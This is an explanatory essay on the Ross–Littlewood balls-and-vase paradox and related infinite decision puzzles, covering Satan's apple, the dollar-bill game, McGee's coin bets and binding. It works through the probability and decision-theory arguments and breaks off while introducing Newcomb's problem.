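# The Ross–Littlewood balls-and-vase paradox and infinite sequences of decisions

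## What is the balls-and-vase puzzle, and is the vase really empty?

The Ross–Littlewood paradox, or balls-and-vase puzzle, is a thought experiment about infinity. Someone puts ten numbered balls into a vase and takes one out, then does the same with the next ten, and so on, infinitely many times before noon. How many balls are in the vase at noon? A common first answer is infinitely many, since each step adds a net nine balls, but most people who have written on the puzzle say none. It is named after J. E. Littlewood, the English mathematician who published it in 1953, and Sheldon Ross, whose probability textbook made it widely known. Philosophers later based puzzles about rational choice on it, and the same structure appears in the ethics of endless futures.

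The procedure is a supertask, an infinite sequence of actions completed in a finite time. If the first action takes a minute and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole sequence takes two minutes. Thomson (1954) coined the word in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, but doubted that it described anything possible. He argued that being able to do each of infinitely many tasks is different from having done them all, just as a lump of chocolate that can be divided into any finite number of parts need not be divisible into infinitely many. The puzzle is about the final state, meaning how things stand at the first moment after every step is over.

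Littlewood (1953) describes the puzzle in one short paragraph of *A Mathematician's Miscellany*. One minute before noon, balls 1 to 10 go into a box and ball 1 comes out. At half a minute before noon, balls 11 to 20 go in and ball 2 comes out. At a third of a minute, balls 21 to 30 go in and ball 3 comes out, and so on. Littlewood concludes that the box is empty at noon because ball n comes out at step n, so every ball, such as number 100, has been removed by then. The exact times don't matter as long as infinitely many steps fit in before noon.

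### Ross's three versions

In the chapter *Axioms of Probability* of his textbook *A First Course in Probability*, Ross kept the additions the same and varied the removals. If we remove ball 10 at step 1, ball 20 at step 2, and so on, the vase holds infinitely many balls at noon, because every ball whose number is not a multiple of ten went in and never came out. If we instead remove balls 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in Littlewood's puzzle, the vase is empty at noon. The two vases hold the same number of balls after every step, so the result at noon depends on which balls we remove, not just how many.

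In Ross's third version chance decides. Each removal picks one of the balls then in the vase, all with equal probability, and he proves that the vase is empty at noon with probability 1. The proof follows a single ball. At the first withdrawal the vase holds 10 balls, so ball 1 survives with probability 9/10. Nine balls remain and ten more arrive, which makes 19, and ball 1 survives the second withdrawal with probability 18/19. Its chance of still being there after n withdrawals is

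9/10 × 18/19 × 27/28 × … × 9n/(9n + 1).

To be in the vase at noon, ball 1 has to survive every withdrawal, and the probability of that is the limit of this product as n grows. Ross finds the limit by turning the product upside down. Each factor 9i/(9i + 1) has the reciprocal 1 + 1/(9i), so the reciprocal of the whole product is

(1 + 1/9) × (1 + 1/18) × (1 + 1/27) × … × (1 + 1/(9n)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum 1/9 + 1/18 + … + 1/(9n) plus other positive terms. This sum is one ninth of the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows past every bound. So the upside-down product does too, and the original product shrinks to 0, though slowly. Ball 1 still has about a 44 per cent chance of being in the vase after a thousand withdrawals, and about 9 per cent after a billion.

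Balls that arrive later skip the early factors (for balls 11 to 20 the product starts at 18/19), but the product still shrinks to 0 without them. So every ball has probability 0 of being in the vase at noon. Ross then uses Boole's inequality to go from each ball to all of them. By this inequality, the probability that at least one of a list of events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Here the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, so the probability that any ball is in the vase at noon is also 0.

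Random removal does not always empty the vase, though. *A Quantum 0 − ∞ Law* (Bauer, 2021) gives the general condition, which depends on the fraction of the balls present that is removed at each step. In Ross's case these fractions are 1/10, 1/19, 1/28 and so on. The vase empties with probability 1 if the fractions add up to infinity; if their sum is finite, infinitely many balls remain with probability 1. The sum is finite, for example, when the batches grow from ten balls to twenty, then thirty and so on, with one ball removed at random after each batch. Removing the lowest-numbered ball instead empties the vase however fast the batches grow.

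Other removal rules give different results, and Norton's *The Probabilistic Urn Supertask* lists several. Removing the lowest even-numbered ball at each step leaves all the odd-numbered balls in the vase. To finish with exactly 127 balls, we can remove the highest ball at each step until the vase holds at least 127, and the 128th lowest at each step after that. The 127 lowest balls then stay in the vase, while every other ball eventually becomes the 128th lowest and is removed. The same method works for any other whole number.

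### Why the running total misleads

After step n of Littlewood's procedure, the vase holds balls n + 1 to 10n. The running total, the number of balls in the vase after a given finite number of steps, is therefore 9n, which grows without bound. We can also track each ball separately to see whether it eventually stays inside or outside the vase. Ball 1 stays outside from step 1, ball 500 from step 500, and in general ball n from step n. The item-by-item limit is the set of balls that eventually stay inside, so here it is the empty set.

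Both calculations are correct, but they take a sum and a limit in different orders. Suppose each ball scores 1 while it is in the vase and 0 while it is out, so that the sum of the scores is the number of balls in the vase. If we add the scores after n steps and then let n grow, the total goes to infinity. If we first let n grow for each ball separately, every score settles at 0, and the sum of those zeros is 0. The number of balls in the limiting set can therefore differ from the limit of the number of balls after n steps.

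The paradox does not depend on the number of balls growing. In Norton's simplified version, ball 1 starts in the vase, and at each stage the next ball goes in and the lower-numbered of the two comes out. The vase holds exactly one ball after every stage and none at the end. If the ball to remove is instead chosen at random, the vase still ends up empty with probability 1. A ball can remain only if, from some stage on, every draw removes the new ball, and that has probability 0 even if each draw is 999 times as likely to remove the new ball as the old one.

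Koetsier (2012), in *Didactiek met oneindig veel pingpongballen*, finds the same numbers in a footrace between Achilles and the Tortoise. They set off one minute before noon on a course of length 2. The Tortoise starts halfway along and Achilles runs twice as fast, so they reach the finish together at noon. Infinitely many flags line the second half of the course, with flag n at a distance of 2^(−log₁₀ n) from the finish. Flag 10n is therefore half as far from the finish as flag n, so whenever Achilles is at flag n, the Tortoise is at flag 10n. The flags that the Tortoise has reached and Achilles has not are numbers n + 1 to 10n, just like the balls in the vase. Their number grows right up to noon and is zero at noon. Neither runner moves at an enormous speed and nobody doubts how the race ends, so a count that grows and then vanishes need not mean that something has gone wrong.

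The jump in the count is tolerable, but Victor Allis, a student at Koetsier's university in Amsterdam in the 1980s, raised a harder case because he thought Ross had reached his answer too easily. In Allis's variant, only nine balls go in at step n, numbered 10n − 9 to 10n − 1. Instead of removing ball n, someone paints an extra zero on it, which turns it into ball 10n. The vase holds balls 2 to 10 after step 1, balls 3 to 20 after step 2, and so on. These are exactly the numbers in Littlewood's vase at every step, even though no ball has left. In a post kept on djm.cc, Allis concludes that this vase ends up with infinitely many balls, none with an ordinary number. The first ball becomes 10 at step 1, 100 at step 10 and 1,000 at step 100, and at noon its number is 1 followed by endless zeros.

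Two vases can thus hold the same labels after every step, yet one ends up empty and the other full. The labels present after each step don't determine the final contents, which depend on what happens to each ball. In Littlewood's vase, every ball is eventually removed, while in Allis's, every ball that goes in stays in.

Koetsier describes a sequel in which the vase has numbered places and every ball must lie on the place that matches its label, so each repainted ball has to move. Step n leaves place n permanently vacant. At noon all the numbered places are vacant, although no ball ever left the vase. The first ball, for example, has moved from place 1 to place 10 to place 100, and so on. If those places converge on some further point inside the vase, continuous motion brings the ball to that point. If the vase consists only of the numbered places, the ball has nowhere to be, and Schmid (2021),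 in *A Step-by-Step Argument for Causal Finitism*, notes that the story then contradicts itself.

Schmid uses the repainted balls to argue that such infinite processes are impossible and, more generally, that nothing can have an infinite causal history. He proposes that if two processes reach the same state after every step, and nothing outside interferes, they must end in the same state, since otherwise the difference at the end would have no explanation. The two vases violate this principle. It is beyond dispute for processes with a last step, because the end state is the state after that step. Without a last step it needs support, and the appeal to explanation is weaker than it looks, because one vase is empty and the other full for a clear reason, which is that somebody took the balls out of the empty one. Schmid would answer that his principle requires only that the vases contain balls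 with the same numbers after each step. But then the principle ignores whether balls were removed, and the outcome depends on that.

### Does "empty" follow from the description?

Every step of the puzzle happens before noon. Littlewood and Ross both infer that ball n is outside the vase at noon because it came out and no step put it back. This does not strictly follow from what happens before noon; it also requires a premise about noon itself. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made the general point in 1962, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* states as a rule that the state of a system at an instant is not a logical consequence of its earlier states.

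Allis and Koetsier (1991), in *On Some Paradoxes of the Infinite*, supplied a principle of continuity for moving bodies. If a ball comes to rest somewhere before noon and stays there until noon, it is still there at noon. This principle is enough to settle all the main cases. In Ross's first version, the multiples of ten come to rest outside and the other balls inside. In Littlewood's version, every ball comes to rest outside. In the repainted version, every ball and every zero painted on it come to rest inside.

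The argument that the vase is empty assumes that the balls' positions carry over to noon. Someone who thinks the vase ends full also relies on continuity, but of the number of balls. Allis replies that not everything can carry over. The sentence "it is not yet noon" is true throughout the procedure and false at the end, so each kind of continuity must be justified separately. He and Koetsier also considered a rival rule on which the vase would end full. Balls 1, 10, 100 and so on share a spot in the vase, each taking over when the previous one leaves. The spot is never vacant for long enough to matter, so one might decree that a "limit ball" sits there at noon. They did not work out whether this rule is consistent, and Allis accepts that other models could give other answers without contradiction.

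Jean Paul van Bendegem took a harsher view in a 1994 paper that called the puzzle an impossible supertask. According to Schmid, he argued that the vase would have to be both empty and infinitely full. Allis and Koetsier replied in 1995, and Schmid credits them with showing that the vase ends up empty if we assume that balls stay where they are unless something moves them. That seems a sufficient answer to van Bendegem, since the contradiction arises only if both the balls' paths and the number of balls in the vase must be continuous, and the puzzle doesn't require both.

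According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016), John Earman and John Norton presented this as an explicit choice in 1996. If each ball's path is continuous in time, the number of balls in the vase jumps at noon from arbitrarily large values to zero. If the number instead continues smoothly to infinity, balls that had left the vase must leap back into it at noon. The two options are equally acceptable logically but not physically, and Earman and Norton favor continuous paths.

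Pérez Laraudogoitia's *On a Puzzle About Sums* gives the clearest reason for that preference. Let the ball that leaves urn A at each step go into a second urn, B. After n steps A holds 9n balls and B holds n. Both numbers grow without limit, so the counts alone give equal reason to expect infinitely many balls in each urn at noon. But by noon every ball has gone into B and stayed there, so A could contain a ball only if one jumped or came into existence from nothing. Following the balls' paths therefore shows that B ends with infinitely many balls, as its count suggests, and A ends with none. Norton also checks consistency, using his one-ball version. He draws the path of each ball as an unbroken curve in a diagram of space and time. The curves fit together without trouble, so the motions can contain a contradiction only if the geometry does too.

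None of this shows that the description alone settles whether the vase is empty, and some philosophers hold that it doesn't. Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, quotes Michael Clark's verdict that the state of the vase at the limit "is not determined". Clark is right if the description consists only of the list of steps. But by the same standard, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the list of Achilles's ever-shorter runs towards a finishing line does not logically put him on the line either. We also need to assume that his path is continuous. Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, argues that Achilles is at the finish, because he must be somewhere and everywhere else is ruled out. That he must be somewhere is itself an assumption about the last instant. If we can fairly assume that Achilles doesn't vanish,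 it seems equally fair to assume that the balls stay where they were last put.

The vase also differs from Thomson's lamp, a supertask in which a lamp is switched on and off endlessly and never settles on either state. Each ball goes into the vase once, comes out once, and then stays where it is, so its position does settle.

### Can anyone finish a supertask?

Gwiazda rejects the question about noon because he thinks nobody could complete all the steps. In his example, which is simpler than the vase, someone burns infinitely many numbered tennis balls, one at a time, at ever shorter intervals.

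1. To complete infinitely many tasks is to bring the number of tasks remaining down to 0.
2. Someone who does tasks one by one can reach 0 only from 1, since doing a task when more than one remains leaves at least one.
3. Someone who attempts infinitely many tasks one by one never has exactly 1 remaining.
4. So there is no point at which 0 remain.
5. So nobody can complete infinitely many tasks.

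Gwiazda supports this with a story about hardworking Hans and lazy Lori, who each have an identical endless pile of balls to burn. After Hans burns each ball, Lori checks whether his remaining task still has the same structure as hers, an endless list with a first item. It always does, so she does nothing. If Hans finishes, his pile is gone and hers is untouched, although their tasks had the same structure after every ball he burned. Gwiazda asks how infinitely many steps that make no progress can add up to a finished job.

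The usual reply is that "complete" can mean either performing a final action or performing every action on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to Thomson and to Earman and Norton. For a finite list the two senses are equivalent. An endless list has no final action, so only the second sense applies, and Hans satisfies it because he burns every ball. Premise 2 is true of every moment that comes directly after a task, but noon, or whatever moment ends the series, comes after all the tasks and not directly after any of them. Lori's check goes wrong in the same way. She compares the shape of the two lists and ignores which balls are on them. Hans does make progress in a simple sense, since each ball he burns stays burnt.

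Gwiazda anticipates the objection and replies that it begs the question, because calling premise 2 false for infinite lists just assumes that supertasks are possible. He also denies that he has tacitly assumed a last task, though he accepts that his argument makes one necessary. But his argument is open to the same charge of begging the question, because everyone grants premise 2 only for finite lists. Koetsier's footrace is also a problem for the premise, since Achilles passes the flags one by one and has none left at noon, yet never has exactly one left. Gwiazda could reply that passing a flag is only part of one continuous run and not a separate task, a distinction several philosophers have made. That would save the premise, but the impossibility of supertasks would then depend on what counts as a task.

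If Gwiazda is right, the vase has no final state, only running totals that grow for ever. He applies this to a version of the puzzle with dollar bills instead of balls, in which a player must choose between two ways of collecting them. His view reverses the usual verdict on which way is better.

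## How can a series of good choices end with nothing?

The dollar-bill game turns the vase paradox into a problem of choice. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), Barrett and Arntzenius imagine a player who starts with no money beside an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At offer n, he can take one bill off the top of the stack, or he can take 2^(n+1) bills and give back the lowest-numbered bill he holds, which the dealer destroys. He doesn't know how many offers there will be. The second option brings a net $3 at the first offer, $7 at the second and $15 at the third, so a player who looks at one offer at a time will always prefer it.

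| Offers so far | Always one bill | Always the big handful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $3 |
| 2 | $2 | $10 |
| 3 | $3 | $25 |
| 10 | $10 | $4,082 |
| All of them | infinitely many bills | nothing |

The last row assumes that the offers come faster and faster and are over by noon. A player who always takes one bill makes the smallest possible profit each time, but gets bill n at offer n and keeps it, so this player has infinitely many bills at noon. A player who always takes the big handful makes the largest possible profit each time, but gives back bill n at offer n. By noon this player has returned every bill and has nothing left, just as every ball has been removed from Littlewood's vase.

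No single greedy choice causes the loss. A player could take the big handful a million times, switch to single bills from then on, and still finish with infinitely many. But anyone who takes the big handful infinitely often finishes with none, however many single bills he takes in between, because every bill he holds eventually becomes the lowest. In Gwiazda's view, nobody reaches the last row of the table, and the greedy player is ahead in every other row.

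García Fronti (2008), in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describes two other objections, both from 2000. Machina argued that the final state is not well defined, and Pulier argued the same about the infinite sum of gains. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in 2002 that nobody has to add up the gains, since one can follow each bill to its end. This seems right for paper money, but it limits the puzzle to things one can follow individually, which excludes dollars in a bank account because they have no serial numbers. García Fronti notes that in a quantum world, where nobody could track individual bills, one could only count them, and the player might well end up rich.

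The puzzle doesn't depend on unlimited wealth. In a 2002 version, each extra bill is worth less to the player than the one before, and infinitely many bills have a finite total value. The greedy player still ends with nothing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses roubles and the same numbers as the vase, with ten received and one burned each time, and the customer pays a million dollars to play.

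### A reward that never arrives

In "Trumped", another puzzle from the same paper, Donald Trump is in Purgatory and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he spends another day in Hell first, and he accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

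The story doesn't specify what happens if he refuses a deal, so suppose that the offers then stop. Someone who accepts n deals and refuses the next one has n bad days followed by 2n good ones, so every extra deal improves the total, as long as he stops at some point.

The philosopher John Pollock, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), posed an older puzzle with the same structure in 1983. He imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. The wine will always be better tomorrow, so someone who keeps waiting for better wine never drinks it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general case, in which an agent can at every step either produce some value or postpone doing so, and describes never producing any as clearly unsatisfactory.

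In these cases, the reward stays in the future, though nobody destroys anything. God never takes back a day in Heaven that Donald has earned, and the wine never goes off.

Trumped also has no equivalent of noon, because Donald's offers come a day apart and no moment comes after all of them. He therefore has no final state to regret, but his history as a whole, over the endless series of days, is bad. In the bill game, by contrast, the greedy player is rich right up to noon, and the loss lies entirely in the final state. If the same offers came once a day for ever, he would be richer than the cautious player every evening and would never run out of money. So the bill puzzle works only if someone can finish a supertask, while Trumped doesn't need that assumption. A reader who sides with Gwiazda has an answer to the bill puzzle but still needs one for Trumped.

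### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and his co-authors also describe a case that involves neither destruction nor delay. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, she stays in the Garden of Eden. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her for greed. Either way, she eats what she took. She cares most about staying and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

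Satan asks Eve to think about piece 1 alone. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave the Garden either way and is better off with the extra piece. So taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever she does about the rest. The same argument works for every other piece. Eve takes them all and loses the Garden, an outcome far worse than eating no apple.

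It is hard to say which piece was Eve's mistake. If she had refused the first piece, the first million, or any other finite number, and eaten the rest, she would still have had to leave the Garden. To stay, she has to refuse all but finitely many pieces. In Trumped, by contrast, a single refusal on any evening would have saved Donald from eternal Hell.

### McGee's coin bets

The philosopher Vann McGee published a case in 1999 in which no rule punishes greed and the chooser still loses for certain. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and a bettor can take any of an endless list of bets on when that happens. Arntzenius and colleagues give these stakes:

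| Bet | Wins | Loses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $0.125 |

In all other cases a bet is void. The first tails comes on toss 1 with probability 1/2, on toss 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and the probability that tails never comes is 0. Bet 2 has an expected gain of 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25. For each later bet, the loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, the win is twice the previous win plus $3, and the expected gain is half the previous one. The expected gains are therefore all positive and add up to $2.

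Suppose that the bettor takes every bet. If the first tails is on toss 1, he wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it is on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10, and if it is on toss 3, he wins $21 and loses $22. If the coin never lands tails, he loses the $1 on bet 1. Whatever the coin does, he loses exactly $1 overall. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the bettor but together guarantee a loss.

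Someone who takes only the first ten bets loses $1 if the first tails comes within nine tosses, which has probability 511/512. If it comes on toss 10, which has probability 1/1024, he wins $3,069, because he didn't take bet 11, which would have cancelled that win. Otherwise he breaks even. His expected gain is just under $2, all of it from that one rare win. With each further bet the uncancelled win gets larger and less likely, and someone who takes every bet has no uncancelled win.

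So the sum of the expectations is $2 and the expectation of the sum is −$1. The two can differ for the same reason as the two counts of balls in the vase, since an expectation is itself a sum over possible outcomes. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, attributes the difference to the stakes being unbounded. If the bettor's running total always stayed within some fixed bound, for any number of bets and however the coin fell, the expected final total would be the limit of the expected running totals.

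Capping what each person can win or lose doesn't solve the problem if there are infinitely many people. Arntzenius and colleagues divide McGee's bets into small ones, each risking $1 for a possible gain of more than $2, and give each to a different person. Everyone now has a good bet, but the man offering the bets is still certain to profit. The researchers compare this to an endless line of friends, numbered from 0, in which friend n hands $n to friend n − 1, so everyone ends up a dollar better off.

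### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the common pattern "discontinuity at infinity". A series of choices, each backed by a plausible principle, leads towards a limiting choice worth much less than one would expect from the values along the way.

| Case | Accept the first n offers | Accept all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Roubles | 9n roubles | nothing |
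| Trumped | n days in Hell, then 2n in Heaven | Hell for ever |
| Satan's apple | n pieces and the Garden | all the pieces and expulsion |
| McGee's bets | an expected gain of $2 − $1/2^n | a certain loss of $1 |

In every row, the middle column improves as n grows. "Accept the first n" also approaches "accept all", in the sense that any given offer is accepted once n is large enough. But the value of accepting all is far from the values of accepting the first n when n is large.

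Bartha and his co-authors compare Eve to a person with circular preferences, who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and so will pay for one swap after another until she is back where she began. Eve prefers two pieces to one, three to two, and so on without end. If she makes all these swaps, she ends up with the whole apple, which she likes less than having none, so she would pay again to return to the start. A trader could exploit her in the same way, although none of her preferences is obviously faulty.

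### When checking one step at a time is enough

Game theorists have a condition that rules this pattern out, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used in 1983 under the name "continuity at infinity". Payoffs are continuous at infinity if the largest possible difference in payoff between two courses of events that are identical for the first k steps shrinks to 0 as k grows. "Accept the first n" and "accept all" are identical for n steps, so under this condition the difference between their values must shrink to 0 as n grows, and accepting all can't be worth less than the limit of the values in the middle column. Satan's apple violates the condition because two histories can be identical for any finite number of pieces and still differ in whether Eve stays in the Garden.

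Discounted payoffs satisfy it if they are also bounded. Suppose the payoffs at any one step differ by at most M, and each step counts for a fraction δ of the step before. Then everything after the first k steps can change the total by at most M × δ^k/(1 − δ), which shrinks to 0 as k grows. If Donald gives each day 90 per cent of the weight of the day before, and counts a day in Heaven as 1 and a day in Hell as −1, then one deal is worth 0.71, two are worth 0.89, three are worth 0.71 again and five are worth −0.25. He should take two deals and stop. With more deals, the value keeps falling towards −10, the value of eternal Hell, so there is no jump at the limit.

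A series of good choices can end with nothing even when the payoffs are bounded. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky imagines an offer of $0.50 today, which the recipient can exchange for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the day after, and so on. The offer always stays below $1, and someone who always accepts the exchange never receives any money.

The condition justifies a common shortcut for testing a plan, which is to check at every possible point whether changing only the choice there, and keeping to the plan afterwards, would give a better result. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, traces this one-step test to David Blackwell's 1965 work and proves that, with continuous payoffs, a plan that passes is the best available. Suppose that some other plan were better. By continuity, choices far enough in the future make too little difference to account for the whole improvement, so copying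 the better plan for some finite number of steps would already help. The last of these changes either helps on its own or can be undone without making the result worse, in which case we look at the one before. Since the changes help together, one of them must help on its own, so the original plan would have failed the test.

Without continuity, the proof breaks down. In Ray's example, a person chooses a or b at each of infinitely many steps and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b passes the test, since a single a changes nothing, but it is plainly not the best plan. "Take every piece" also passes, since refusing any one piece leaves Eve with less apple and doesn't save her from expulsion. Yet that plan is worse than taking no pieces.

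Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (2015) attributes such failures to the lack of a last decision from which to reason backwards. In its example, two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at turn t gives each player 1/t if t is even and −1/t if t is odd, and never stopping gives each player 1. If the first player always continues and the second always stops, both get 1/2. The second player would get only 1/4 if she continued once before stopping, and only 1/6 if she continued twice, but she would get 1 if she continued every time.

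They also show that the test doesn't require full continuity. The payoff may drop suddenly at the limit, as long as it never jumps up there. In Trumped, the payoff only drops, and the test rejects Donald's plan of always accepting because a single refusal would improve it. In Satan's apple, the payoff also jumps up. If Eve refuses the first n pieces and takes the rest, she has to leave, however large n is, but if she refuses them all, she stays.

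Discounting works for Donald because his offers come a day apart. In the dollar-bill game, infinitely many offers fall within the last second before noon, so a player who discounts according to clock time gives almost the same weight to all of them.

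## What should someone do who faces endless good offers?

One answer is that nobody could ever face endless good offers. Machina and Pulier objected to the dollar-bill game on these grounds. Machina argued that the trouble came from fitting infinitely many offers into a minute. He built one version in which wealth stays constant and another in which nobody decides anything, to show that the player's choices were not the source. Arntzenius and Barrett (2002) replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* that both critics had misunderstood the game and supertasks in general. According to García Fronti, they also addressed the energy needed to move infinitely many bills. If each exchange leaves the bills closer to the line between bank and player, later exchanges take less and less energy, and the total stays finite.

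Machina is right that the offers alone don't determine the final state, just as the list of steps doesn't determine what ends up in the vase. But if we assume that bills stay where people put them, the greedy player ends with nothing. Machina's objection doesn't help Eve either. She could choose all her pieces of apple in a single decision, which involves no supertask, and God's rule would then determine whether she stays in the Garden.

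If nobody can finish a supertask, as Gwiazda argues, the big handful is the rational choice. Gwiazda compares players by their running totals, treating each endless list of totals as a single hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. The cautious player's list is 1, 2, 3, … and the greedy player's is 3, 10, 25, …, which is larger at every step and so represents a larger number. A player who takes two dollars each time ranks between them.

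The method is less convincing when the lead keeps changing. With 2, 4, 6, 8, … and 3, 3, 7, 7, …, each player is ahead at every other offer. Ranking these lists requires an ultrafilter, a rule that fixes which sets of positions count as "almost all" of them. Under some ultrafilters the odd-numbered offers count as almost all, and under others the even-numbered ones do, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice. Gwiazda counts this as a good feature because the method always gives an answer. As advice about money it looks like a weakness, since nothing about the money is a reason to choose one ultrafilter over another.

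Running totals also give a sensible result for Trumped. Donald's total falls for ever if he always accepts, so he should stop at some point. But the method doesn't determine when, because accepting one more deal before stopping is always better.

A more drastic proposal is to restrict decision theory itself, by ignoring choices among infinitely many options or by putting an upper limit on how much anything can be worth to a rational person. Arntzenius and colleagues call this "craven" and would accept it only as a last resort. They challenge the limit on value with the example of Methuselah, who says that for any chance p, however small, there is some number n such that he would rather have chance p of n extra years of life than a dollar for certain. The value of n years must then be more than the value of a dollar divided by p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. Methuselah's preferences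 seem coherent, but no scale with an upper limit can represent them.

A limit on value would not prevent Eve's loss. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives an example in which the first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size, and expulsion is worth −10. The whole apple is then worth 1 and every possible outcome lies between −10 and 1, but Eve still ends up at −9 if she takes every piece.

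Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, proposes a narrower restriction. We should maximize expected value at each step if these conditions hold: each choice is among finitely many sets of bets fixed in advance, each set has a well-defined value, the events that settle it are independent of all other events and choices, and the final outcome is the sum of the results. Satan's apple fails the last condition because expulsion depends on the whole collection of pieces. McGee's bets fail the independence condition because the same coin settles all of them. Pruss says that few of the known puzzles are counterexamples to this principle, though one of his own is, and he worries that such a complex principle may look ad hoc. Even if the principle is true, Eve learns from it only that she can't rely on piece-by-piece reasoning, and she still has to decide which pieces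 to take.

### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose Eve must list all the pieces she will take in a single decision. Satan argues that taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, so her list must include piece 1, and likewise every other piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors accept the premise but reject the inference, and they explain the inference's appeal with a case where it works.

Suppose someone is choosing a party outfit from a finite wardrobe, and one pair of green pants goes better with any combination of other clothes than any other pants do. Since there are finitely many outfits, at least one is as good as any other. Any such outfit must include the green pants, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it.

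The proof works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best list, because she can improve any finite list by adding a piece, and any infinite list is worse than taking nothing. If rationality required her to choose every dominant option, she would have to take the whole apple, although many better lists are available. "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" concludes that rationality does not require choosing dominant options in infinite cases. Eve should compare whole lists and ignore the argument about single pieces.

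That rules out taking everything but doesn't say which finite list to choose. With Meacham's sizes, the first ten pieces make up 99.9 per cent of the apple, so any long finite list is nearly as good as possible. Someone whom God lets choose any finite number of years to live may have no such guideline. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, then for any choice there are others that are better by as much as you like. Arntzenius and his colleagues then stop asking what is rational and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one. Meacham instead allows any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit or, if there is no limit, above some very high threshold. This allows Eve to stop worrying, though the choice of margin or threshold is arbitrary.

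Some of McGee's coin bets resist even a ranking. If a bettor takes only the odd-numbered bets, the expected value is

1/2 × $3 − 1/4 × $10 + 1/8 × $21 − 1/16 × $46 + …

The terms are $1.50, −$2.50, $2.63, −$2.88 and so on, so the sum does not converge. The bettor can still see that taking no bets is better than taking all of them, and that taking some finite number is better than either. Arntzenius and his co-authors accept having no general verdict on packages without a defined value.

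### Choosing one piece at a time

If Satan offers the pieces one after another, Eve's position depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning fix her future choices now so that she can't reconsider them. If she can, she might commit at the start to taking only the first million pieces. Her choice is then the same as when all the pieces are offered at once, with many good plans and no best one.

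If Eve cannot bind herself to a plan, what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect later ones. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Satan's argument works only if her later choices will be the same whatever she does now. If she is always sure that they will be, then according to Arntzenius and his colleagues she is rationally required to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she still does better by taking the next one and nothing holds her to her resolution.

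To make this easier to accept, the authors replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 knows he can't influence the others, so Satan's argument applies to his piece. He should say yes, and so should every other adviser.

This verdict assumes causal decision theory, in which an act's merit depends on what it would bring about. In evidential decision theory, it depends on how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs the act. If adviser 37 thinks the others reason as he does, his own refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, so an evidential theorist sees a reason for him to refuse. The authors are causal theorists and reject that reason.

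The example of the advisers is a strong case when separate people make the choices, but a single person's intentions usually affect what she does later. If Eve's resolution makes her even somewhat likely to stop, the argument that she must take everything no longer applies to her.

However, the influence has to be extremely reliable, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each offer. She has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten million offers without a lapse, and about one chance in 22,000 of getting through a hundred million. Over infinitely many offers, she will lapse infinitely often with probability 1, and God will expel her. Binding fails in the same way if each step carries its own small risk.

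### Is it fair to blame the lack of binding?

Arntzenius and his co-authors think an Eve who can't bind herself is unlucky, not irrational. Meacham turns this defense into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this rule, bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. He rejects the rule, but first shows how it would affect a different debate.

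In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that always holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal theorists take both, since the money is already in place, and usually leave with a thousand. Evidential theorists take only the closed box, usually leave with a million, and argue that the difference in winnings counts against causal theorists' reasoning.

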